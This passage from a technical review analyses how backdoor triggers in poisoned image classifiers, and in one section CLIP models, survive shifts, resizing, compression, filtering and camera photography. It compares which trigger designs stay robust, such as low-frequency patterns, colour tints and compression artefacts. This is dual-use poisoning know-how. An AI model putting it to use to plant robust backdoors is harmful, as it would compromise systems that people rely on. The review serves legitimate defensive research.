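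Their own control makes this explanation doubtful. When they skipped the final compression, the ASR usually changed by at most one percentage point, so compression at that stage could explain only very small peaks. The peaks could also come from striding, which makes the network sensitive to shifts. The face network repeatedly halves its grid of features, and after three halvings one step on the grid corresponds to eight pixels. No experiment has separated these explanations here, but repeating the shifts on uncompressed photographs with a network that shrinks its grid differently would do so.

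The small effect of JPEG is a useful but narrow result. The trigger was a conspicuous square blended at a strength of 0.7, so we can infer little from it about how JPEG affects faint, finely detailed patterns.

Pasquini and Böhme found no visually imperceptible transformation that pushed the ASR below 0.5, and they described the attack as somewhat robust. Image scale may help explain why this differs from the CIFAR-10 results. Three pixels are more than 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but just over 1% of the width of the 224-pixel images in the age test. The square trigger was also computed to suit the network, while the CIFAR-10 patch was an arbitrary pattern.

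### Varying the trigger during training

Li and colleagues' experiments support the claim that pixel triggers are fragile, but they also provide the main counterargument. Li and colleagues trained new networks with random flips and random shrinking of up to four pixels. They transformed the clean images as well as the poisoned ones, because the black borders that ShrinkPad adds could otherwise have become a trigger.

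With its shape and starting position unchanged, the corner patch then reached 100% on both networks with no transformation, after a flip, and after shrinking by two or four pixels. The blended version stayed at 98.7% or higher. In the saliency maps, the networks remained sensitive to the patch after ShrinkPad. These results are strong evidence that the earlier fragility came largely from training on one fixed version of the trigger rather than from specifying the trigger as pixels.

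The ASR fell steeply when the test-time shrinking exceeded the four-pixel maximum used in training. In a separate series, Li and colleagues held the test-time shrinking at four pixels and varied the training maximum. As that maximum rose towards four, the ASR climbed from near zero to almost 100%. The networks had learned to recognise the patch over the range of shrinking used in training, with little sign of a general tolerance for resizing.

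For the label-consistent attack on VGG-19, random transformations during training raised the ASR after four-pixel shrinking from 3.7% to 90.9%, but lowered it on untransformed images from 95.6% to 86.0%. On ResNet-34, the ASR on untransformed images fell by about two percentage points. Li and colleagues attributed the loss to the small number of poisoned images. This attack altered a quarter of the images in one class, or 2.5% of the whole training set, while the other attacks poisoned 20% to 25% of the set. With fewer examples, the network has less chance to learn the trigger at every position and size. This explanation is plausible, but the attack also differed from the others in keeping the correct labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of poisoned images.

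### The four-corner trigger and random cropping

Tsipras and colleagues had designed the four-corner trigger for the related problem of data augmentation. Many developers randomly flip and crop their training images so that a network learns to cope with small changes, and the attacker does not choose these transformations. A flip moves a corner patch to the other side, and a crop can cut part of it off. Tsipras and colleagues therefore put a copy in each corner, so that at least one stays visible after a crop, and mirrored the copies so that a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged.

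Without augmentation, the one-corner and four-corner triggers performed about equally well on CIFAR-10. With random flips and crops of two pixels, the one-corner trigger became almost useless, while the four-corner trigger worked better than before. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that augmentation makes the images harder to classify, so the network relies more on an easy cue such as the trigger.

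The failure of the one-corner trigger seems to conflict with the 100% achieved by the randomly transformed corner patch. Two differences could explain this. ShrinkPad keeps the whole patch inside the image, whereas a two-pixel crop can remove most of a 3×3 patch. The poisoned images in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* also kept their correct labels, so the network could learn to classify them with less reliance on the trigger. Random changes during training strengthen a backdoor only if the trigger stays recognisable and still helps the network predict the training labels.

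The extra copies also gave some protection against shrinking, as the table shows. After a two-pixel reduction on VGG-19, the four-corner trigger kept an ASR of 67.1%, compared with 22.7% for the single patch. This may be partly because four copies give four chances for one to land in its original position. The advantage almost disappeared after a four-pixel reduction. Symmetry makes a trigger immune to flips but doesn't guarantee similar protection against resizing.

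### Replications on larger images

The original position test used tiny images, two convolutional networks, one patch and a 25% poisoning rate. Few attackers could poison that much of someone else's data. The high rate might also have taught the networks an unusually exact version of the trigger, because they saw so many identical examples. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with other networks and 224×224-pixel images.

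They began with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and slid a 3×3 trigger across all 900 possible positions. The backdoor responded reliably only at the position used in training, and the average ASR over all positions was around 10%. If the test included images of the target class, that average may mean the trigger had no effect. A trigger trained at the centre of the image was as tied to its position as one trained in the corner, so image borders cannot fully explain the dependence on position. This network ends in layers that can give each position its own weight.

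The trigger was also fragile in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues trained the model with a patch in the top left corner, then tested nearby positions by moving the patch one pixel at a time. The average ASR was 5.04% for a 3×3 patch and 7.52% for a 9×9 patch. ResNet-18 averages its features over the whole grid before its last layer, so the result fits the earlier argument that averaging need not erase position.

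### Vision transformers

Vision transformers behaved differently in some of the tests. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, here 16×16 pixels each, and turns each one into a vector. Its layers then combine information from all the squares at once, wherever they are. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on ImageNet with a trigger that filled the central square, then moved the trigger to each of the 196 squares in turn. The average ASR was 99.30% for a trigger that replaced the original pixels and 79.76% for a fainter one added to them.

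These averages look like a reversal of the convolutional result, but they depended heavily on where the trigger was placed during training. When the faint trigger was placed in the top left square, it worked well only in that square's row and column, which together contain 27 of the 196 squares. The average for a central trigger also rose from 67.01% to 98.89% when Liu and colleagues made the added pattern eight times stronger.

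In their comparison of complete attacks, a conventional BadNets patch reached 99.93% at its trained position on ImageNet but averaged only 1.17% over all squares, which is further reason not to call transformers tolerant in general. The convolutional and transformer tests also do not isolate the effect of the architecture, because they used triggers of different sizes and strengths and the ResNet-18 test had no central patch.

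The step size also limits the comparison. Liu and colleagues moved the trigger by whole squares, so the network received an identical square in a new place each time. A shift of two or three pixels would split the trigger across neighbouring squares and change the contents of each. A high average over whole-square moves therefore does not predict the effect of a small shift or slight resize.

Varying the trigger's position during training also helped transformers. In a fairly direct test, Liu and colleagues kept the same faint pattern but alternated it between two squares across training images. For three pairs of positions away from the corners, this improved the average ASR by 10.37%. Alternating between two opposite corners gave an ASR of only 68.82%, lower than using a single central position. Their full attack used nine positions and averaged 97.70% over all squares on ImageNet with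 only 1% of the training images poisoned, so wide tolerance does not require a high poisoning rate. But the attacker controls the training and adjusts the trigger and network together, so the full attack's results don't isolate the effect of varying the position.

### Position and size in an object detector

The same group, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), ran similar tests in *DETOUR* on a detection transformer, which locates and labels several objects in one picture by passing it through a convolutional network and then a transformer. They trained the detector on 640×640-pixel images, using a 50-pixel patch in the top left corner as the trigger to make it label every object as a person.

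Within a region 80 pixels wide near that corner, the patch's average ASR was about 83%, whether the test moved it in steps of two, three or four pixels. Across the whole image, the average was only 5.9%. The high ASR near the corner agrees with the prediction that larger patches should withstand small shifts better, since a patch 50 pixels wide still covers 94% of its old area after a three-pixel shift to one side.

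A separate series on patch size supports the same conclusion. Averages rose from 12.8% for a 10-pixel patch to 51.3% for the largest. But Liu and colleagues scanned the same 80-pixel region for every size, so larger patches had less room to move. The larger patches may have done better partly because they moved shorter distances.

Training with the 50-pixel patch at two positions raised the average over the whole image from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.43%, depending on the pair of positions. The gain was limited to places near the trained positions. When these were far apart, the patch often failed at places far from both, much as the CIFAR-10 networks failed with shrinking outside the range used in their training.

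For the resizing tests, Liu and colleagues changed only the patch and kept its top left pixel in place. The ASR was 87% at the original width of 50 pixels, about 70% at double that width and below 10% at 10 pixels. As in the face network, shrinking the patch did more harm than enlarging it. When they added the pattern to the existing pixels instead of replacing them, enlarging did much more damage than before. The ASR fell from 76% to about 30% with enlargement and to about 20% at the smallest size. These changes are large compared with ShrinkPad's four-pixel setting, which reduces an image's width by an eighth, while the smallest patch here had its width reduced by four fifths.

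## Comparative experiments: which pixel triggers survive compression and filtering

Moving and resizing a patch tests the theory's predictions about position. Researchers test its predictions about frequency and strength by applying the same compression or filter to different triggers. If the theory is right, faint, finely detailed patterns should disappear, while strong or smooth patterns should mostly survive.

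### The triggers compared

Seven kinds of pixel trigger are relevant to this comparison, including the opaque patch from *BadNets* and the faint blend. The patch has high contrast but covers few pixels, while the blend modestly changes pixels across the whole image.

WaNet warps the image by moving each pixel a small distance according to a fixed, smooth map. Flat areas such as sky hardly change, but pixels along edges change more. If an edge separates brightness 100 from brightness 200, moving it by a quarter of a pixel changes a pixel beside it by about 25 levels.

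BppAttack reduces the number of levels each colour value can take, which leaves slight steps in smooth areas. FTrojan adds fixed amounts to a few middle- and high-frequency wave patterns, producing a faint texture over the whole picture.

The last two triggers avoid fine detail. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tints the whole image by adding the same three numbers to the colour of every pixel. LADDER (Liu and colleagues) uses a search program to pick small changes to a few low frequencies, so the brightness rises and falls gently across the picture.

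### When every image passes through the same codec

Li, Chen and Chen base their attack scenario on how people share datasets. An attacker adds triggers to some of the images, compresses the whole collection and publishes it, and the victim trains on the decompressed images. In their experiments, clean and poisoned images pass through the same codec, a program that compresses and decompresses images. Both therefore have compression artifacts, and only what remains of the trigger can distinguish the poisoned images.

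Their main codec was Mbt-2018, a neural network trained to compress images. With compression, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier was 12.5% for FTrojan, 44.2% for BppAttack and 77.6% for WaNet. Without compression, Liu and colleagues measured 99.8% for FTrojan and 99.9% for WaNet on a similar network.

FTrojan's score of 12.5% probably means that the network learned no backdoor, since test images already in the target class could account for about 10 percentage points. In a harder version of the attack, the trigger is meant to make the network label each class as the next one on the list, so correctly classified images no longer count as successes. FTrojan scored 1.1% in that version.

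The order of the three triggers agrees with the theory. FTrojan adds faint waves, the kind of detail that codecs discard. BppAttack depends on gaps between permitted colour values, which decompression tends to fill. If only 0, 8, 16 and so on are permitted, for example, the decompressed image will often contain values such as 5 or 11. WaNet makes larger changes along edges, which a codec has to preserve reasonably well to keep the picture recognisable.

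However, Li, Chen and Chen poisoned each attack's usual share of the training set, which was 5% for FTrojan, 10% for WaNet and 20% for BppAttack. This difference may partly explain WaNet's advantage over FTrojan, but not its advantage over BppAttack, which had twice as many poisoned images as WaNet.

WaNet's success also varied greatly between networks. On CIFAR-10 it was 77.6% on ResNet-18, 51.3% on pre-activation ResNet-18, 28.1% on SENet and 16.7% on MobileNetV2. The networks that learned the backdoor better also lost more accuracy on clean images. Compared with clean networks trained on compressed images, the four backdoored networks lost 8.9, 6.6, 3.7 and 2.2 percentage points respectively.

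One explanation is that a compressed, slightly warped image looks much like a compressed ordinary one, so a network that assigns the warped images to the target class would also assign some clean images to it. BppAttack shows the same pattern, with clean accuracy falling by 5.5 points on ResNet-18 and by 1.6 on MobileNetV2, where its ASR was only 13.1%. The pattern does not hold on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where WaNet reached an ASR of 79.0% on ResNet-18 while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

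On CelebA, FTrojan scored between 27% and 31% on all four networks, and BppAttack between 31% and 33%. Because these rates vary so little across networks, they may reflect how often the networks choose the target class anyway, rather than partial survival of the triggers. In the version of the attack that turns each class into the next, FTrojan's rate on ResNet-18 was 3.5%, BppAttack's was 19.2%, and WaNet's was 55.6%.

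The choice of codec made little difference. Li, Chen and Chen repeated the CIFAR-10 test on ResNet-18 with three conventional codecs (JPEG, JPEG 2000 and BPG) and two more learned ones. Across all six codecs, FTrojan stayed between 10.8% and 13.1%, BppAttack between 43.7% and 48.3%, and WaNet between 73.3% and 78.3%.

Two clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, were also tested on German traffic signs. After compression, the attack success rate was 10.0% for Sleeper Agent and 17.3% for Narcissus. These low rates fit the theory, since both attacks rely on tiny, high-frequency changes. But networks also learn triggers less readily from clean-label attacks, and without uncompressed scores from the same network it is hard to say how much of the weakness comes from compression.

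In a separate test, Li, Chen and Chen filtered high frequencies out of triggered images. The result supports the theory, but the filter also removes detail from the pictured object. In a test by Liu and colleagues, even a small Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its close neighbours, reduced clean accuracy from about 92% to 66%.

An attacker who controls how the images are encoded can restore much of the lost success, but the restored triggers may still be fragile. On traffic signs, further JPEG compression at quality 90 cut FTrojan's restored ASR from 89.3% to 25.6%.

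### When only the test images are compressed

Most other studies train the network on uncompressed images and apply compression only at test time. These tests measure transformation robustness as defined earlier, and their results seem to conflict.

*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered the ASR of a random noise trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.6%. The ASR fell from 100% to 54.7% for a pattern computed from the network's responses, and only from 99.8% to 85.6% for a logo made of the word "TEST". The paper's summary says that compression lowers the success of common backdoor attacks to less than 10%, but that figure describes only the noise trigger on CIFAR-10.

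On face photographs 224 pixels wide, the logo and the computed pattern both kept about 96% of their success, while the noise trigger fell to 11.5%. Image size may explain why the computed pattern did so much better there. JPEG uses blocks of a fixed size, so a shape drawn across more pixels has lower frequencies within each block, while random noise has fine detail at any size.

The noise result is therefore consistent with Li, Chen and Chen's findings on faint, fine patterns, and the logo result is consistent with studies in which visible patches survive. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the *BadNets* patch still worked on 97.9% of images after JPEG compression at quality 90 and on 92.6% at quality 50. FTrojan's success rate fell to 9.4% at quality 90 and 8.6% at quality 50.

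In the same study, Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of frequency. They searched for a trigger four times with the same attack settings, limiting it to low, middle or high frequencies in three runs and allowing all frequencies in the fourth. All four triggers worked on more than 99% of unprocessed images. After JPEG compression at quality 90, the low-frequency trigger still worked on 89.9% of images, while the other three worked on less than 10%. At quality 50, the low-frequency trigger worked on 79.8%. The triggers may have differed in strength, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the gap is very large.

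The search over all frequencies also produced a fragile trigger, at 9.6%. An attacker who looks for an effective and inconspicuous pattern without restricting its frequency may well find one that JPEG compression removes.

The triggers ranked differently under filtering. The patch that survived JPEG fell to 15.1% after a 3×3 Gaussian blur, while the low-frequency trigger kept 95.2%. Yet the patch kept 88.1% after a 3×3 Wiener filter, which also smooths the image, and 96.4% after a 5×5 one. A Wiener filter typically smooths less where neighbouring pixels differ strongly, so it tends to preserve a high-contrast patch, whereas a Gaussian blur smooths every area equally and mixes the patch with its surroundings.

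The brightness results in this study are hard to explain. Raising the brightness by 10% cut the attack success rate of the middle- and high-frequency versions of LADDER to about 10%, although brightening should slightly strengthen a pattern. It also lowered clean accuracy to between 70% and 83% for most attacks, a large loss for such a mild change. Clipping, rounding or some other step in the software may also have altered these images.

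### Why a tint survives compression

A uniform colour shift is a zero-frequency component of the image, which JPEG preserves well. When Jiang and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 test images at quality 75, their colour trigger's success rate fell from 97.6% to 96.9%, while a blended trigger's fell from 96.0% to 16.7% and WaNet's from 96.1% to 13.1%. After ShrinkPad with a two-pixel reduction, the colour trigger still had a 93.6% success rate because a uniform tint doesn't depend on position.

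The colour trigger shows that a network can learn a uniform change if it is distinctive enough, despite the earlier doubt about smooth triggers that resemble ordinary variation. With 5% of the training images poisoned, clean accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. With 10% poisoned, it fell by 5.7 points on traffic signs. Such losses are plausible where ordinary pictures contain similar colours, or where colour helps to identify the object.

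Another colour shift can weaken a colour trigger. When Jiang and colleagues tinted test images at random in 50 trials, the attack success rate fell considerably in some trials and hardly at all in others. The tint worked as a defence only when it shifted colours in the opposite direction to the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess that direction.

Not every whole-image colour change survives. A trigger in the style of an Instagram filter kept 92.6% after ShrinkPad but 23.2% after JPEG. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to their search, which selects a shift that a test network learns easily, while the filter is fixed in advance, but they did not test this explanation separately. Photo filters can also alter contrast and texture, which compression may affect more than a plain tint.

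### Where the results conflict

Results conflict most clearly for the *BadNets* patch. Jiang and colleagues found that its ASR fell to 41.6% after JPEG compression at quality 75, but Liu and colleagues measured 92.6% under heavier compression, at quality 50, so the quality setting can't explain the difference. Both groups used CIFAR-10, similar networks and a poisoning rate of 5%. The most likely cause is the design of the patch, because "BadNets" refers to a method that can use different patterns. A large white square changes many JPEG coefficients by several quantization steps, while a small coloured pattern loses detail to both rounding and JPEG's reduced colour resolution.

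Compression quality does matter when the trigger stays the same. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) tested One-to-N, an attack that changes the brightness of a visible square by different amounts to select different target classes. Its ASR fell from 87.4% to 68.3% at quality 75 and 57.7% at quality 50. The backdoor has to distinguish several strengths of the same square, so even a moderate change in brightness can make the model predict the wrong target class. They reimplemented the attack because its code was unavailable, so these figures are less certain.

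Their comparison also shows that a trigger can survive one transformation and fail under another. WaNet still succeeded on 99.7% of images after shrinking and padding, but on only about 0.5% after JPEG compression at either quality. The square succeeded on 12.9% after shrinking and padding and on more than half after JPEG. According to Hou and colleagues, subtle, widespread changes are sensitive to compression because of their high-frequency content, while a small square is sensitive to shrinking because its position and appearance are fixed.

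The same attack can score very differently in different studies. After JPEG compression at quality 75 on CIFAR-10, the Input-Aware attack, which generates a different pattern for each image, had a success rate of 49.7% in tests by Jiang and colleagues and 1.7% in tests by Hou and colleagues. Counting images that already belong to the target class, which make up 10% of the dataset, could explain only a small part of this gap. The two groups may have trained the attack differently or processed the images differently before compression, but there is no way to tell without a shared set of trained networks.

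Another apparent conflict comes from when the images are compressed. WaNet nearly always fails when only the test images are compressed, but it kept 77.6% on ResNet-18 when the training images went through the codec too. Compressing both lets the network learn the warping in the same form that appears at test time, whereas a network trained on uncompressed images learns features that compression later changes.

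WaNet's training method may make the problem worse. *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the attack needs a "noise" mode to be effective. In this mode, the network also trains on images with randomly altered warping under their correct labels. It learns to ignore warping that is close to the trigger but not the same, so it may also ignore a compressed trigger.

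Compression seems to largely erase FTrojan's pattern, which fails at both stages, but mostly alter WaNet's. If a network cannot learn a trigger even from compressed examples, compression has probably removed nearly all the usable information. Compression may only have changed the trigger if it fails only when the network has trained on uncompressed examples. WaNet's low rate on MobileNetV2 suggests that the remaining warping is weak enough for some networks to miss.

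The choice of codec mattered little for ordinary triggers, but it matters more when an attacker prepares for compression. Li, Chen and Chen adjusted a Narcissus trigger to survive one learned codec, which raised its ASR on traffic signs from 23.5% to 67.5%. With a different learned codec, its ASR was only 11.1%. A test with a single codec can therefore overstate how well such a trigger survives compression in general.

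### Compression artefacts as the trigger

A transformation can itself be the trigger. Yang and colleagues compressed some training images and gave them the target label, without adding any pattern, and the network learned to recognise the compression artifacts. With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate was at least 99% on all four datasets they tested, including CIFAR-10, a traffic-sign dataset and CelebA.

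JPEG compression cannot remove this trigger from a test image, because the trigger consists of JPEG artefacts. Related formats can also activate the backdoor. A network trained with JPEG artefacts as the trigger classified between 41% and 97% of WebP images as the target class, depending on the dataset, and a network trained with WebP artefacts did the same for 86% to 100% of JPEG images.

The drawback is that ordinary users compress their pictures too. If a website saved every upload as a JPEG with similar settings, clean images would activate the backdoor and the owner would soon notice the errors. The trigger works as intended only if the clean images used in training and deployment lack the same artefacts.

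CelebA's photographs are already stored as JPEG files, yet compressing some of them again still produced a working trigger. The second compression leaves its own marks, so the network can learn to separate images compressed twice from images compressed once. These results show that the difference between the two groups matters more than the presence of compression.

This difference shrinks when all images then pass through the same codec. Li, Chen and Chen tested the attack by Yang and colleagues and a later one that also uses JPEG. With shared compression, the two attacks scored 23% and 27% on CIFAR-10 and about 30% on CelebA. The later attack was at a disadvantage because it normally adjusts the compression and the classifier together, whereas Li, Chen and Chen used fixed JPEG compression. Their result therefore shows how it performs when the attacker can alter only the data.

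Artefacts also complicate a result from Xue and colleagues, who added compressed copies of the triggered images to the training set and trained the network to treat each copy like its original. On CIFAR-10, this raised the noise trigger's ASR after JPEG from 6.6% to 98.8%. The increase looks like strong evidence that the network can learn to recognise the noise even after compression, whereas FTrojan failed in the shared pipeline.

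However, three quarters of the poisoned images in this experiment were compressed and the clean ones were not, so the network could have learned the compression artefacts as a second trigger, as in the attack by Yang and colleagues. The noise may also have been strong enough to leave learnable traces, and the high score alone is not enough to separate the two explanations. Compressing clean test images without adding the noise would help separate them. If the network assigned many of these images to the target class, the artefacts would account for at least part of the improvement.

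### Invisibility against robustness

Jiang and colleagues argue that making a trigger harder to see often makes it less robust. This makes sense for compression, because codecs discard the fine detail that contains many invisible triggers.

The table lists results for CIFAR-10. The processing applies only to test images unless stated otherwise, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Trigger | Processing | Before | After | Tested by |
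|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | JPEG, quality 50 | 98.8 | 92.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Patch (*BadNets*) | JPEG, quality 75 | 100.0 | 41.6 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Patch (*BadNets*) | Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 98.8 | 15.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| "TEST" logo | JPEG, quality 50 | 99.8 | 85.6 | Xue and colleagues |
| Noise pattern | JPEG, quality 50 | 100.0 | 6.6 | Xue and colleagues |
| Blend | JPEG, quality 75 | 96.0 | 16.7 | Jiang and colleagues |
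| Colour shift | JPEG, quality 75 | 97.6 | 96.9 | Jiang and colleagues |
| WaNet | JPEG, quality 75 | 99.9 | 0.6 | Hou and colleagues |
| WaNet | Learned codec, training images too | – | 77.6 | Li, Chen and Chen |
| BppAttack | Learned codec, training images too | – | 44.2 | Li, Chen and Chen |
| FTrojan | Learned codec, training images too | – | 12.5 | Li, Chen and Chen |
| FTrojan | JPEG, quality 90 | 99.8 | 9.4 | Liu and colleagues |
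| LADDER, low frequency | JPEG, quality 50 | 99.9 | 79.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| LADDER, low frequency | Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 99.9 | 95.2 | Liu and colleagues |

Stronger triggers tend to survive better, but not always. LADDER's trigger is fainter than FTrojan's and survives far better. The overall sizes that Liu and colleagues report imply that a typical colour value changes by about 1.5 levels out of 255 for LADDER and 2.2 for FTrojan. At such strengths, a pattern's survival depends more on its frequency than on its size.

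The colour shift avoids the conflict in another way. It changes every pixel, and a person might notice the tint when comparing the triggered image with the original, but would have no reason to find it suspicious when seeing the triggered image alone. An attacker can change a picture more if it only has to look natural than if it has to match the original closely.

There is less reason to expect a trade-off between invisibility and robustness for shifts, flips and rotations, because a visible pattern can depend on its position as much as an invisible one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two properties in *Poison Ink*, whose trigger hides colour information along edges. To test invisibility, they showed 30 volunteers pairs of images, one clean and one triggered, and asked them to pick the clean one. Guessing would give a 50% error rate. To test robustness, they trained every network with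 random transformations and measured each attack's average ASR on ImageNet over unprocessed, flipped, shrunk, rotated and cropped images.

Visibility was a poor guide to how well a trigger withstood these transformations. The volunteers always recognised both the *BadNets* patch and a trigger that imitates reflections in glass, but the patch had an average ASR of only 58.6%, compared with 96.3% for the reflection trigger. A trigger hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which changes each value very slightly, fooled the volunteers 51.7% of the time and had an average ASR of 41.5%. *Poison Ink* fooled them 53.3% of the time and had an average ASR of 97.5%.

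A trigger can be too faint to work even on uncompressed, unfiltered images. On CIFAR-10, the trigger in the least significant bits worked on only 14.9% of such images, close to the rate expected without a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network ignored it as random noise.

In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, shrinking and padding images reduced FTrojan's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10.0%. Training with random transformations raised the ASR under the same test to 99.1%. Li, Chen and Chen found no such recovery when they trained networks on compressed images. Compression and shrinking need separate explanations because shrinking and padding left enough of the pattern for a network to learn, whereas compression did not.

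## Tests with cameras and evidence across image domains

The tests so far changed image files by known amounts. When someone photographs a trigger, many changes happen at once. Distance determines how many pixels the trigger covers, the viewing angle distorts its shape, light alters its colours, and the camera adds blur and noise before it compresses the file. Instead of the digital test's C(T(S(x))), a camera test computes

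C( K( S(s) ) )

where C is still the classifier, s is the scene in front of the lens, S now places the trigger in that scene, and K is everything that the camera does. K is different for every photograph. It includes effects that are hard to simulate, such as how a sticker bends or reflects light. But when an attack fails in a camera test, the tester can't easily tell which change caused the failure.

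### The same triggers on screen and on paper

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *BadCLIP++*. They attacked CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits best. They printed the triggers of six attacks as stickers and put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and food packaging. They photographed the objects with two phones, varying the angle, distance and lighting. Some stickers were bent or partly hidden. The models had trained only on digitally altered images.

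| Attack | Digital success (%) | Success with printed stickers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0 | 17.9 |
| TrojVQA | 98.3 | 16.0 |
| BadEncoder | 89.0 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 0 |
| VLTrojan | 2.7 | 0 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 65.0 |

Four attacks that worked on at least 89% of digital images worked on fewer than 18% of the photographs. Poor photographs cannot explain this drop, because the models' clean accuracy was higher in the camera test (about 75%) than in the digital test (about 59%).

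In another experiment, they stamped the triggers digitally onto ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of everyday objects. The BadNets model's clean accuracy fell from 58.7% to 43.5%, but its attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed, at 95.9%. An unfamiliar picture around the trigger barely weakened the attack as long as the trigger's own pixels stayed intact.

BadCLIP++ uses a pattern resembling a QR code and places it at random positions during training. Liang and colleagues attribute its better result partly to the pattern, but the attack also trains the model differently, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. They were also testing their own attack against older ones, and their description of the camera test omits the number of photographs, so the 65% figure is less certain than reporting it to two decimal places implies.

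### Faces

Face recognition software usually finds the face, crops the picture around it and resizes the crop to a fixed size. A near face and a distant one therefore fill about the same part of the crop, and a pair of sunglasses covers roughly the same pixels in both. The trigger's position should matter less here than it did for a patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest of the face tests. The researchers took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, and 2,670 of these showed a trigger. The seven triggers were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers retrained the last layers of three existing face networks on 224×224-pixel images,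 with a quarter of the training set poisoned, and used each volunteer in turn as the target.

On the VGG16 network, six of the seven triggers reached an average attack success rate (ASR) between 98% and 100%, while earrings reached only 69%. The lowest rate for the other six was 81%, for white tape on another network, DenseNet. Without a trigger the rate was 10%, as one would expect if photographs of the target person counted as successes.

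The earrings failed because people wear them away from the centre of the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face and retrained VGG16, the ASR rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the bandana to the neck lowered its ASR from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses there lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. Maps of the regions that most influenced the network's decisions centred on the face, even for photographs with earrings. Wenger and colleagues retrained the network for each location, so the ASRs measure how easily it learns a trigger in a given place, not the effect of moving a trigger after training.

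DenseNet was an exception. According to the group's *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”*, sunglasses at the neck worked on 100% of photographs, compared with 95% on the face, but clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. The group suggests that a network that can't use the trigger well learns facial features from the poisoned photographs instead, then mistakes ordinary faces for the target. The sunglasses may therefore account for only part of the 100% success rate.

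The square trigger tested earlier on face photographs worked best when it did not overlap the face, but an attacker had computed that square to suit the network. Earrings are small everyday objects, and most layers in Wenger and colleagues' networks had learned only to recognise faces.

#### Blur, compression and noise

Wenger and colleagues imitated a bad camera or a slow connection by degrading only the test photographs. They blurred them with windows up to 40 pixels wide, compressed them with JPEG at 39 levels of severity, and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 60 brightness levels. In their plotted results, the sunglasses and the bandana kept a high ASR even where clean accuracy visibly fell. For some of the smaller triggers, ASR fell along with clean accuracy.

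This agrees with the theory. A bandana is a large area of strong contrast, so most of its signal lies at low frequencies. A 40-pixel window is almost a fifth of the image's width and would erase any fine pattern. However, part of the high ASR could come from the blur itself, because the backdoored network may tend to classify heavily blurred faces as the target person. Applying the same blur to photographs without a bandana would show how much.

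In a small video test that came closer to real use, Wenger and colleagues filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting and extracted the faces automatically. The attack success rate was 95%.

They also pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas into the training photographs and tested the resulting networks on people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones, so digital training alone can't explain why the printed stickers failed against CLIP. The stickers varied much more in angle and position, and no face crop brought them back to a standard place.

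#### Objects that resemble the trigger

A network that recognises a bandana from many angles may also respond to other things that look like one. The supplement reports tests with 26 other accessories, including scarves, hats and headbands. More than half of them activated the bandana backdoor in over 50% of photographs. An owner would probably notice such errors.

The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, with an average false activation rate of about 20%. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever activated it. This was because three of the volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs, so the network had to learn to distinguish those glasses from the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues retrained the network without those three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The specificity of a physical trigger therefore depends on the clean images as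 well as the poisoned ones.

### Traffic signs

Traffic-sign classifiers usually receive a crop of the sign, resized to a small fixed input. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the sign's orientation as the trigger, rotating training images by a fixed angle and labelling them as 20 km/h speed limit signs. For the camera test, they turned a real stop sign to the same angle and photographed it 30 times at each of four angles. The table shows their results when rotated stop signs made up 0.05% of the training images.

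| Rotation | Digital success (%) | Success with the real sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| 30° | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| 45° | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| 90° | 92.5 | 87.8 |

In the digital images the background turned with the sign, but in the photographs only the sign turned. A network that relied on a tilted background would have failed on the real sign, so the results at the three larger angles are good evidence that the network had learned the sign's own orientation.

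The 15° trigger was weaker, and in a separate run with rotated signs of every class, its success rate fell from 57.7% to 14.4%. Wu and colleagues suspect that outdoor conditions disturb small rotations. Ordinary signs also lean a little, and the clean training images include leaning signs with their correct labels.

Each of the 30 photographs accounts for more than three percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little. If the trials were independent, 28 successes in 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 98%. The real uncertainty is larger because the photographs all show one sign against one background and are not fully independent.

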